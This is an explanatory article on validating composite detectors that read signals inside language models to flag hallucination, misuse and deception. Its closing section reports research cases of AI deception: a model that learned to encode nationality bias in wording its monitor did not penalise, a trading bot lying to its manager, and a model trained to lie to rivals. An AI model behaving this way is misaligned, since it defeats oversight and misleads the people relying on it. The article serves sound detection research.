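# Validating detectors that combine several signals from inside AI models

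## What a composite detector is and what its validation must show

A composite detector is a classifier that combines several measurements taken inside a language model into one score. Developers build such detectors to catch hallucination (fluent output that is false, or that a given source document does not support), deception, and misuse such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They are appealing partly because they add little computation, since the model already produces the values they measure as it reads or writes a text. Detectors that use a single measurement are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the misuse detectors in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini model.

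Developers have to fit the combination on labelled examples, which are usually scarce. The resulting detector can perform very well on those examples and much worse on other data, so validation has to determine where it still performs well.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list one layer at a time. These revised lists are the model's activations, which many papers call hidden states. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses open models for its trivia and safety tests, and an activation in those models holds between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers.

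Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to one. A token with more weight contributes more to the revised list. After the last layer, the model turns the activations into output probabilities, one for every token that could come next.

An internal signal is a number computed from activations, attention or output probabilities while a model processes a text, such as the share of attention that falls on a source document or the model's average confidence in its most likely next token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to predict a property such as "this request is harmful". Its output can serve as one signal among several. The signals can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. For example, in *Hallucination Detection via Activations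 of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) run finished answers through a small open model and measure its signals.

### From signals to one score

The usual formula is logistic regression:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(b + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_k z_k), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Each $z$ is a signal standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that signals on different scales become comparable. Each $w$ is a weight, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and the sigmoid maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

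Here is the calculation for one answer and three signals, using invented numbers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its output probabilities.

| Signal | Raw value | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Weight | Weight × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a probe at layer 16 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Share of attention on the source document | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
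| Average entropy of the output probabilities | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 1.90. With a bias of −1.5 the total is 0.40, and sigmoid(0.40) is about 0.60. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector flags the answer.

The formula shows eleven numbers that came from data: three means, three standard deviations, three weights, the bias and the threshold. That undercounts badly. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers brings 4,096 weights of its own, and several choices never appear in the formula at all. The full list of what somebody fitted or chose looks like this:

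- the layer or layers that supply each signal
- the attention heads
- the pooling rule, which turns one value per token into one value per text (the average, the maximum, the last token)
- the scaling, meaning the means and standard deviations
- the weights and the bias, including those inside any probe
- the threshold

A detector can require labelled data even when it appears to involve no fitting. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) describes a detector that simply averages its members' outputs, but the selection step kept 7 layers and 58 attention heads because each had scored well enough on a labelled split. The detector in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) needs no optimiser and builds its direction from ten pairs of examples, but it uses two more labelled slices, one to pick the layer and one to set the threshold. The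 number of signals can also understate the number of inputs. The eighteen signals of Singh and colleagues expand to between 491 and 2,135 inputs, depending on the model, because the detector measures several of them separately in every layer or head.

Development data are all the data used to choose or fit anything on the list. A locked detector is one whose signals, weights, scaling and threshold were fixed before the test.

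### Ranking, alarms and probabilities

Ten invented cases are enough to define the usual measures. A case is "positive" if it has the property the detector is meant to detect. Score B is the same as score A except that its bias is 2 higher.

| Case | Truth | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | positive | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | negative | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | positive | 0.50 | 0.88 |
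| 5 | negative | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 6 | positive | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 7 | negative | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 8 | negative | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 9 | negative | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10 | negative | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The base rate, the share of cases that are positive, is 4 in 10.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. Score A ranks 21 of them correctly. The three errors are that case 4 scores below case 3, and case 6 scores below cases 3 and 5. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Score B puts the cases in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.875.

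The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the detector flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, score A flags cases 1 to 4, for a TPR of 3/4 and an FPR of 1/6. Score B flags cases 1 to 7, for a TPR of 4/4 and an FPR of 3/6.

Probability calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Score A predicts 0.40 on average, which matches the base rate. Its five highest scores average 0.64 and three of those five cases are positive; its five lowest average 0.16 and one is positive. Score B predicts 0.73 on average for the same cases, which is far too high. (Ten cases can illustrate calibration but not establish it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration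 curve.)

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have, because many clinical risk scores also use fitted weights to combine several measurements into one probability. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real counterpart to scores A and B, two British models of cardiovascular risk that had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a validation study of 2 million patients. At the usual 20% risk threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and the second would select 206. The second model overestimated risk, which no one could have told from its slightly higher AUROC.

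A change in the base rate need not change TPR or FPR, because TPR is computed only from positives and FPR only from negatives, but it does change the share of alarms that are correct. In the table, three of score A's four alarms are correct. If instead 1% of 10,000 requests were positive and the two rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 75 of 100 positives and raise 1,650 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. A model built where positives are common also tends to predict probabilities that are too high where positives are rare.

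### Four claims that a test can support

"The detector works" may mean that it works on new examples from the same source, on new domains, on new models, or at a chosen alarm threshold, and each of these claims requires separate evidence.

Testing a detector on new examples from the same source requires cases that resemble the development data but played no part in building the detector. The detector normally performs worse on these cases than on the development data, and the difference shows how optimistic the original figure was. The clinical literature calls this internal validation. It checks "reproducibility and overfitting", in the words of *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but does not establish whether the model works in other places. Internal validation requires a clean split between training and test data. Rows in a dataset are often related, and when ten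 answers respond to one request, the request is the independent unit and counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined the published split of a benchmark for predicting refusals and found that 207 of its 969 test requests also occurred in the training set.

A domain is a task or source of text with its own subject, format and rate of positive cases. A detector can fail on a new domain because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the property of interest. Answer length would be a shortcut if the hallucinated answers in the development data happened to be longer. A legitimate signal can also behave differently in a new domain. Singh and colleagues tested their general classifier, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 as the reading model, on a collection not used for training or calibration. The classifier's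 AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.816 on the held-out part of their main benchmark. Several signals reversed direction on the new collection, which they attribute to its longer source documents.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe trained on one model may not work on another. A probe with 4,096 weights cannot be applied to an activation of 2,048 numbers, and even models of equal width may represent the same information along different directions. Transfer is easier between closely related models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On the prompt set used for training, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is good evidence that probes can be reused between a model and its direct descendants, but much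 weaker evidence for reuse across model families, meaning groups of models that share a developer and an architecture line, such as Llama or Qwen. It also covers only single probes. A composite of entropy and attention shares avoids the width problem because each signal is one number in any model, but the typical size of that number can still differ between models.

The claim about an alarm threshold overlaps with the other three, because a threshold that works on one source, domain or model may fail on the next. AUROC cannot test this claim because it is calculated without choosing a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC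 moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. As the invented score B shows, raising every score equally preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but can push harmless cases over the threshold.

Gao found the opposite failure, too few alarms. The detector, again a single probe, predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction an attacker had planted in the output of one of the agent's tools. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance to give false alarms on 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The contrast remains, but it is less sharp than these figures suggest, because the AUROC measures performance on single attempts while the detection rate measures it on cases of up to ten attempts. The test also had two fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand.

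### Frozen and refit transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two experiments that answer different questions. In frozen transfer, they apply a detector unchanged to a new domain or model. In refit transfer, they repeat the building procedure with labelled data from the new domain or model and test the resulting detector.

For clinical models, Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning procedure. A hospital might build a risk model on data from 1990 to 2000. If it keeps using that model, the gap between the data and the current patients grows every year. If it retrains every year on the previous ten years of data, the gap stays constant, and the hospital needs to validate the retraining routine. Published studies often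 leave the target of validation unclear. Of 90 clinical papers from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation, Alpers and Westphal found that 55.6% specified what kind of transfer they were testing.

Frozen transfer shows an operator whether a detector of hallucination or misuse can stay switched on when the task or the model changes. Refit transfer shows a builder whether the same recipe will produce a good detector for the new task or model, given enough labels. Refitting produces a second detector, so a strong refit result is a same-source result for that detector and gives no assurance about the first one.

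A detector transferred unchanged from other models can perform much worse than one trained on the tested model. Bakker and Louizos described each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts. This gives every model the same number of coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can be applied unchanged to a model of a different width. They trained probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, probes transferred from other models averaged an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.962 for probes trained on the tested model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the averages were 0.725 and 0.891. The information was present on TruthfulQA too, but a decision rule learned on another model recovered only part of it. These were single probes; in a composite, the scaling and relative weights of the signals would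 also have to transfer.

Some experiments fall between the two. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained hallucination detectors on English answers and tested them on Arabic ones, and the reverse. It rescaled the signals separately in each language because the models' token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. The detectors were fitted without labels from the target language, but they were not locked either, because their scaling had changed.

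In the invented three-signal example, suppose the average share of attention on the source document is 0.20 in a new domain instead of 0.30, with everything else the same. Under the old scaling, the answer still scores 0.60 and the detector flags it. With the mean reset to 0.20, the answer's attention share of 0.22 is slightly above average, so the score drops to about 0.48 and the detector no longer flags it.

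## Choosing the signals and fitting the weights

The three signals in the invented example were given, but a developer has to decide what to measure, in which layers and heads, and how to weight the results. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hallucination detector built from only two kinds of signal, in enough detail to follow every step. The detector, also called ReDeEP, is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step puts documents into the prompt and the model answers from them.

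Sun and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model contradicts accurate documents because it makes too little use of them and relies too much on what it memorised in training. ReDeEP has one measurement for each of these suspected causes.

### What ReDeEP measures

The external context score measures how far an answer draws on the documents. For one attention head and one token of the answer, the calculation has three steps:

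1. Take the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most attention.
2. Average the activations of those tokens after the last layer. Call the average $e$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $e$ and the answer token's own last-layer activation $x$:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The head's attention only determines which document tokens enter the comparison, so this signal differs from the share of attention in the earlier example. A head can attend to the right passage and still score low if the answer token represents something else, which seems to be common. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and asked GPT-4o whether the most-attended passage was the one relevant to the error. It was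 the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases, which suggests that the model usually attended to the right information but failed to retain it.

The parametric knowledge score measures what the model adds from memory. After its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and which interpretability researchers associate with stored facts. To see what the network adds, ReDeEP uses the "logit lens", a technique that applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation. This gives the next-token probabilities that the model would produce if it stopped there. ReDeEP computes them just before the feed-forward network ($p$) and just after it ($q$), and takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

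$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

Suppose only two tokens were possible and the network raised the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.9. Then $m$ is (0.7, 0.3), the two sums are 0.087 and 0.116, and the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence would be 0 if the network left the probabilities unchanged, and it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

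### How ReDeEP selects heads, layers and coefficients

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 layers, which provide more than a thousand candidate signals. On the training part of RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the hallucinations, 1,006 of the heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. The feed-forward networks in later layers had higher scores for hallucinated answers.

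Sun and colleagues keep only the highest-ranked heads and layers. They rank heads without labels, using a "copying" score calculated from the model's weights that reflects how strongly a head passes on the tokens it attends to. They choose layers by how strongly each layer's score correlates with the hallucination label, so this step requires labelled data. As a check, they scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five selected feed-forward networks by ten. Each change disturbed the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same change to neighbouring heads or layers. This is evidence that the selected parts matter to the model, but it doesn't test how well their scores detect hallucinations.

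For an answer of $T$ tokens, with selected layers $F$ and selected heads $A$, the score is

$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_{t,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_{t,l,h}\right)$$

where $P$ is the parametric knowledge score. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens. It pairs each chunk of the answer with the document chunk that receives the most attention, and a separate embedding model measures the similarity of the pair.

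The paper describes α and β as regression coefficients, but the settings in its Appendix I look like the outcome of a search. α is always 1, and β is a round number between 0.1 and 1.8. Sun and colleagues chose the settings on RAGTruth's validation set and, for a second collection called Dolly, by two-fold validation. They did so separately for each model, dataset and version:

| Model | RAGTruth, tokens | RAGTruth, chunks | Dolly, tokens | Dolly, chunks |
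|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 head, 10 layers, β = 0.2 | 3 heads, 4 layers, β = 0.6 | 4 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 | 7 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 heads, 17 layers, β = 0.6 | 9 heads, 3 layers, β = 1.8 | 4 heads, 5 layers, β = 0.6 | 11 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 heads, 30 layers, β = 0.4 | 2 heads, 5 layers, β = 1.2 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 |

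ReDeEP is about as simple as a composite detector gets, yet its settings vary widely between datasets. For Llama-3-8B, the token version uses 30 layers on one dataset and a single layer on the other. The settings should vary less if they reflect a stable fact about where a model stores memorised knowledge. They also affect performance. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran ReDeEP on Dolly with settings tuned on RAGTruth and got an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*).

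### Fitted weights and equal weights

ReDeEP has one free coefficient, so trying out values is enough. With more signals, developers usually fit the weights by logistic regression, often with a penalty on large weights. The fitting procedure then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, $p_i$ is the predicted probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is L2-regularised logistic regression. The penalty is close to essential when there are more weights than examples. Without it, the procedure can usually separate the development data perfectly and keeps improving the fit by making the weights ever larger.

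The alternative is to give the signals equal weights instead of fitting them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for this in a 1979 paper on "improper linear models", which are weighted sums whose weights are not optimised for the data. The method is to choose signals that are known to matter, orient them so that a higher value always points towards the positive class, standardise them and add them up. Dawes argued that such sums often predict nearly as well as fitted ones, and can do better when there are few examples, because fitted weights pick up the noise in a small sample.

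Part of the reason is that the exact weights change the score less than one might expect. Take two standardised signals with correlation ρ, and compare the plain sum with a sum that uses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{(w_1+w_2)(1+\rho)}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}\,\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+2\rho w_1 w_2}}$$

If the first signal should have three times the weight of the second, the plain sum still has a correlation of 0.89 with the ideal score when the signals are uncorrelated. This rises to 0.96 when the correlation between the signals, ρ, is 0.5, and to 0.99 when ρ is 0.8. A developer with 100 labelled examples may well introduce more error by estimating the 3:1 ratio than by ignoring it.

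However, an equal-weight score depends heavily on the choice of signals. A useless signal gets as much influence as a good one, and a signal with the wrong sign makes the score worse. An equal-weight score built on the best ten of a thousand candidates can also easily overfit. Equal weights also don't protect against a change of domain like the one in which several of Singh and colleagues' signals reversed direction.

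### Correlated signals make weights unstable

Signals from one model tend to be correlated, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations and many heads attend to the same tokens. It is then hard to estimate how much weight each signal in a correlated group should get, although the group's total weight is fairly easy to estimate.

Ordinary least-squares regression shows this most simply, and logistic regression behaves in much the same way. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of two standardised signals with the standardised label, and ρ their correlation with each other. The fitted weights satisfy

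$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{1+\rho}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{1-\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.95, the sum of the weights is the sum of the correlations divided by 1.95. The difference between the weights is the difference between the correlations divided by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20, noise included. Here are three invented samples from one source:

| Sample | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_1 + w_2$ |
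|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.49 |

A developer with sample A might report that signal 1 is nine times as important as signal 2, while one with sample B might report the reverse. A developer with sample C might conclude that signal 2 counts against hallucination, even though signal 2 correlates positively with hallucination in all three samples. Swings this large are not unusual with 100 examples, because the standard error of each weight is about 0.28.

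A weight measures what a signal adds once all the others are in the formula, rather than the signal's overall importance. When signals are correlated, this added contribution is small and noisy. The weight also depends on the signal's units and on how many components are summed to produce it. In ReDeEP, β multiplies a sum over anywhere from 1 to 11 attention heads, so we can learn little about how much each detector relies on the documents by comparing a β of 0.2 in one setting with a β of 1.6 in another.

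If the weights have the right total, their instability doesn't matter as long as the two signals move together. An answer that scores 1 on both signals gets about 0.5 from all three sets of weights. But an answer that scores 1.5 on signal 1 and 0.5 on signal 2 gets about 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Such answers would be very rare in the development data, because a gap that large between the signals is more than three standard deviations from the average. In a new domain they could be common, and then an arbitrary feature of the sample used to fit the weights would determine the detector's output.

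The L2 penalty helps here. In the least-squares version, it adds λ to both denominators. With λ = 0.2, the difference between the correlations is divided by 0.25 instead of 0.05. The weights become 0.27 and 0.19 in sample A, 0.19 and 0.27 in B, and 0.30 and 0.14 in C. When correlated signals predict about equally well, the penalty moves the fitted weights towards Dawes's equal weights.

### One classifier or several

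A developer can give all the features to one classifier (early fusion), or train a classifier on each signal and combine their outputs (late fusion). Late fusion is called stacking if the combining step also has fitted weights. A joint classifier can use interactions between signals, for example if high entropy is a warning only when attention to the documents is low. But it has to fit far more weights at once, and a strong signal can dominate training so that weaker ones go unused.

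In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) compared the options on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained a separate L2-regularised logistic regression on every attention head and every layer, which gave 1,280 head detectors and 40 layer detectors for the Llama model. They used half of the validation data to pick the 30 best heads and 10 best layers. They used the other half to build an ensemble of at most ten detectors, adding the one that raised the AUROC most at each step. A final logistic regression combined the detectors' outputs.

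The averages below are over the three models and two datasets:

| Combination | Attention heads | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best detector | 0.779 | 0.820 | – |
| One classifier over the joined features | 0.768 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Plain average of detector outputs | 0.818 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Weighted average | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Stacking | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.824 |

For attention heads, the separate detectors clearly beat the joint classifier, by about 0.05. For hidden states, the two perform about equally. The plain average is within 0.005 of stacking in all 18 comparisons, a smaller difference than the 0.01 to 0.04 by which repeated runs of a single configuration typically varied. Dawes's argument therefore holds up well, but only for the last step of combining the detectors, because each detector has fitted weights and was selected using labelled data. The smaller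 dataset has only 1,730 examples, which leaves about 86 in each half of the validation set for choosing among more than a thousand detectors, so the selected detectors will look better than they are.

Compressing the hidden states first made more difference than the choice of combination method. Miyazato and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter one that keeps most of the variation. On the larger dataset, this raised the AUROC of the best single layer in the Llama model from 0.755 to 0.857. They had about 3,100 training examples and each activation had 4,096 numbers, so the uncompressed detector had more weights than examples.

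### How much combination adds

A composite detector needs to beat its own best signal, but papers do not always report this comparison prominently. In Sun and colleagues' results, ReDeEP's full score beat the better of its two measurements in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and version, raising AUROC by 0.002 to 0.104, with a median gain of 0.036. They give no uncertainty intervals for these gains, and the full score had an extra coefficient to tune.

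The most careful test is Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*. Their detector predicts whether an answer is correct, which is a different target from faithfulness to the documents, since an answer can faithfully repeat a document that is wrong. It reads four families of signals from Qwen3.5-9B:

- hidden states, meaning the full activation at layer 17
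- token probabilities, as five numbers per token such as the entropy
- what each attention and feed-forward step adds to the activation, and how far it pushes the model towards the token it produces
- how attention flows between the question, the documents and the answer

Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four signal families. Hidden states were by far the strongest single family. The best of the 15 networks used three families, and adding the fourth did not help. The final detector combines the outputs of three networks, chosen on validation data, and performs about as well as one that combines all 15.

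They trained on 30,000 questions that require several facts and tested on new questions from the same sources, then on three collections of simpler questions that played no part in training. The gains in AUROC over hidden states alone were:

| Test questions | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | +0.007 | +0.005 |
| PopQA | +0.007 | +0.006 |
| Natural Questions | +0.021 | +0.016 |
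| TriviaQA | +0.010 | +0.019 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA in both settings and, barely, on the training sources without documents. Combining signals seems to help most on unfamiliar questions, where a single signal is weakest, but even there it adds at most 0.02. Each weaker family was right on between a third and a half of the cases that the hidden-state detector got wrong. The gain is still small because the weaker families are also wrong in many cases where hidden states are right, and the detector can't determine in advance which one is right.

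Adding signals can also make a detector worse. In EnsemHalDet, adding attention heads to an ensemble of hidden states lowered the AUROC in four of six settings. Liu and colleagues rebuilt ReDeEP as a baseline and got 0.658 for the full score, against 0.664 for its feed-forward measurement alone. This shows that a gain from combining two signals can disappear when the task and model change, but it isn't a fair test of ReDeEP as a faithfulness detector, because the target was correctness.

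Liu and colleagues also measured importance directly, using two tests that gave very different results. In one, they replaced a family's values with their averages inside a finished network, without retraining it. Doing this to the hidden states changed 38.5% of the decisions in the setting without documents, while doing it to the token probabilities changed 3.9%. In the other test, they rebuilt the detector without hidden states. On questions from the training sources, the AUROC fell only from 0.839 to 0.832, so although the finished network relied heavily on hidden states, the other families held nearly the same information. They were a weaker substitute on Natural Questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.754.

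The signals in the attention family are redundant in the same way, on a smaller scale. In one of the networks, neutralising the eight most influential heads caused no more disruption than neutralising eight random ones. A developer who keeps the "best" eight heads is probably making a fairly arbitrary choice among many sets that would work as well, which may be part of why ReDeEP's settings vary so much.

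### Rules in place of weights

In a weighted sum, a strong value on one signal can make up for a weak value on another, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a chat about filing a tax return involves taxation throughout, but a tax scam detector should not flag it if nobody makes a threat, however strong the taxation signal is.

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with hand-written logical rules. It defines 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation", "create content" and "personal information", and trains one classifier to recognise them in the model's activations. The rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation", and the rule for phishing is "create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)". Changing a rule requires no retraining as long as the concepts it uses already exist. The operator can also see which concepts led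 to an alarm and at which words they occurred.

GAVEL still involves a lot of fitting. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the concept classifier on 300 texts per concept and set each concept's threshold using 50 misuse conversations from each of nine categories. They also chose which layers to read, and they used the attention output because it gave an average TPR of 95.5%, against 82.3% for the feed-forward output. Any examples that guided the wording of a rule also count as development data.

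On Mistral-7B, the rules had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a conventional classifier trained directly on the misuse categories. They differed more in false alarms. On harmless conversations about closely related subjects, the conventional classifier had an FPR of 7% on average and 35% for phishing, while the rules stayed at or below 2% in every category. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the test conversations and the texts used to train the concepts, which probably made the concepts easier to recognise. On conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, the rules had an FPR of 8.8%.

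The way GAVEL evaluates its rules may add to the false alarms. In these experiments, a concept generally counted as present if the classifier found it anywhere in the conversation, so longer conversations gave the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly found a concept in 1 of every 10,000 segments, and the mistakes were independent, it would wrongly find that concept in about 5% of 500-segment conversations. An AND rule with two concepts gives a false alarm if the classifier wrongly finds both, or if it wrongly finds one when the other is really present, as taxation is in any chat about tax returns.

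## Checking labels and ruling out shortcuts

Almost every choice in building a composite detector depends on labels. If the labels mark something other than the intended property, or if a shortcut correlates with them, the fitted score may detect the wrong thing. Testing on more data of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because that data has the same labeling error or shortcut.

### Deception is hard to label

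An annotator can check for hallucination by comparing an answer with its source document. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, so a model that is simply mistaken does not count as deceptive.

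Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be trying to mislead its owner about needing the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries alone don't show whether this was planned concealment or a habit of phrasing. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

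Role-play also makes it hard to label answers as honest or dishonest. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, puts models in situations where a character has a reason to lie. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It wrote stage directions describing its ramrod posture and professional calm, then assured him that the documents were safe. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the suspicion. The same doubt applies to a popular test scenario in which a model plays a trading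 bot, trades on inside information and then lies to its manager about it.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one context and then count a contradictory statement in another context as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then it was mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

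Each way of getting better labels has its own problems. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. However, every positive case then contains text about deceiving someone, so a detector can succeed by recognising such text, and any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled honest. Researchers can instead try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Examples of these are easier to produce, but researchers still have to find out what the model believes. Even if they train a known belief into the model, they have to check that the model actually holds it.

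This limits what we can conclude from a high AUROC. If the positive cases were role-play, the AUROC measures how well the detector finds role-played lies, and testing whether it also finds strategic deception would require better examples. Smith and colleagues don't claim that existing detectors would miss strategic deception, and their evidence doesn't show it.

### When the detector recognises the instruction

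The easiest way to collect deceptive answers is to tell the model to lie in half of the cases and to be honest in the rest. There are four possible kinds of case, and a dataset built this way contains mostly the first two:

| Instructed to lie? | What the model does | Deceptive? | Would a detector of the instruction flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | lies | yes | yes |
| no | answers honestly | no | no |
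| no | lies for its own ends | yes | no |
| yes | answers honestly anyway | no | yes |

A detector that recognises the instruction to lie gives the same results on the first two rows as one that recognises lying. It is wrong every time on the last two rows, and the third row matters most for safety.

An instruction can produce false answers even when it doesn't mention lying. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, adds that the correct answer would help them build a weapon, and tells the model to reply with only a single letter. The dataset counts a wrong letter as deception if the model would normally know the answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to reveal this, so it seems more likely that Gemma was combining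 a refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how completely two labels can be confused. In a simple game, the system prompt tells a model whether a flag is set to 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. If a probe for truth is fitted only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are identical in every conversation, so the fitting data cannot determine which of them the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

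In conversations with rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are opposite labels. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In those conversations, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, which means it ranked the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. The low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000.

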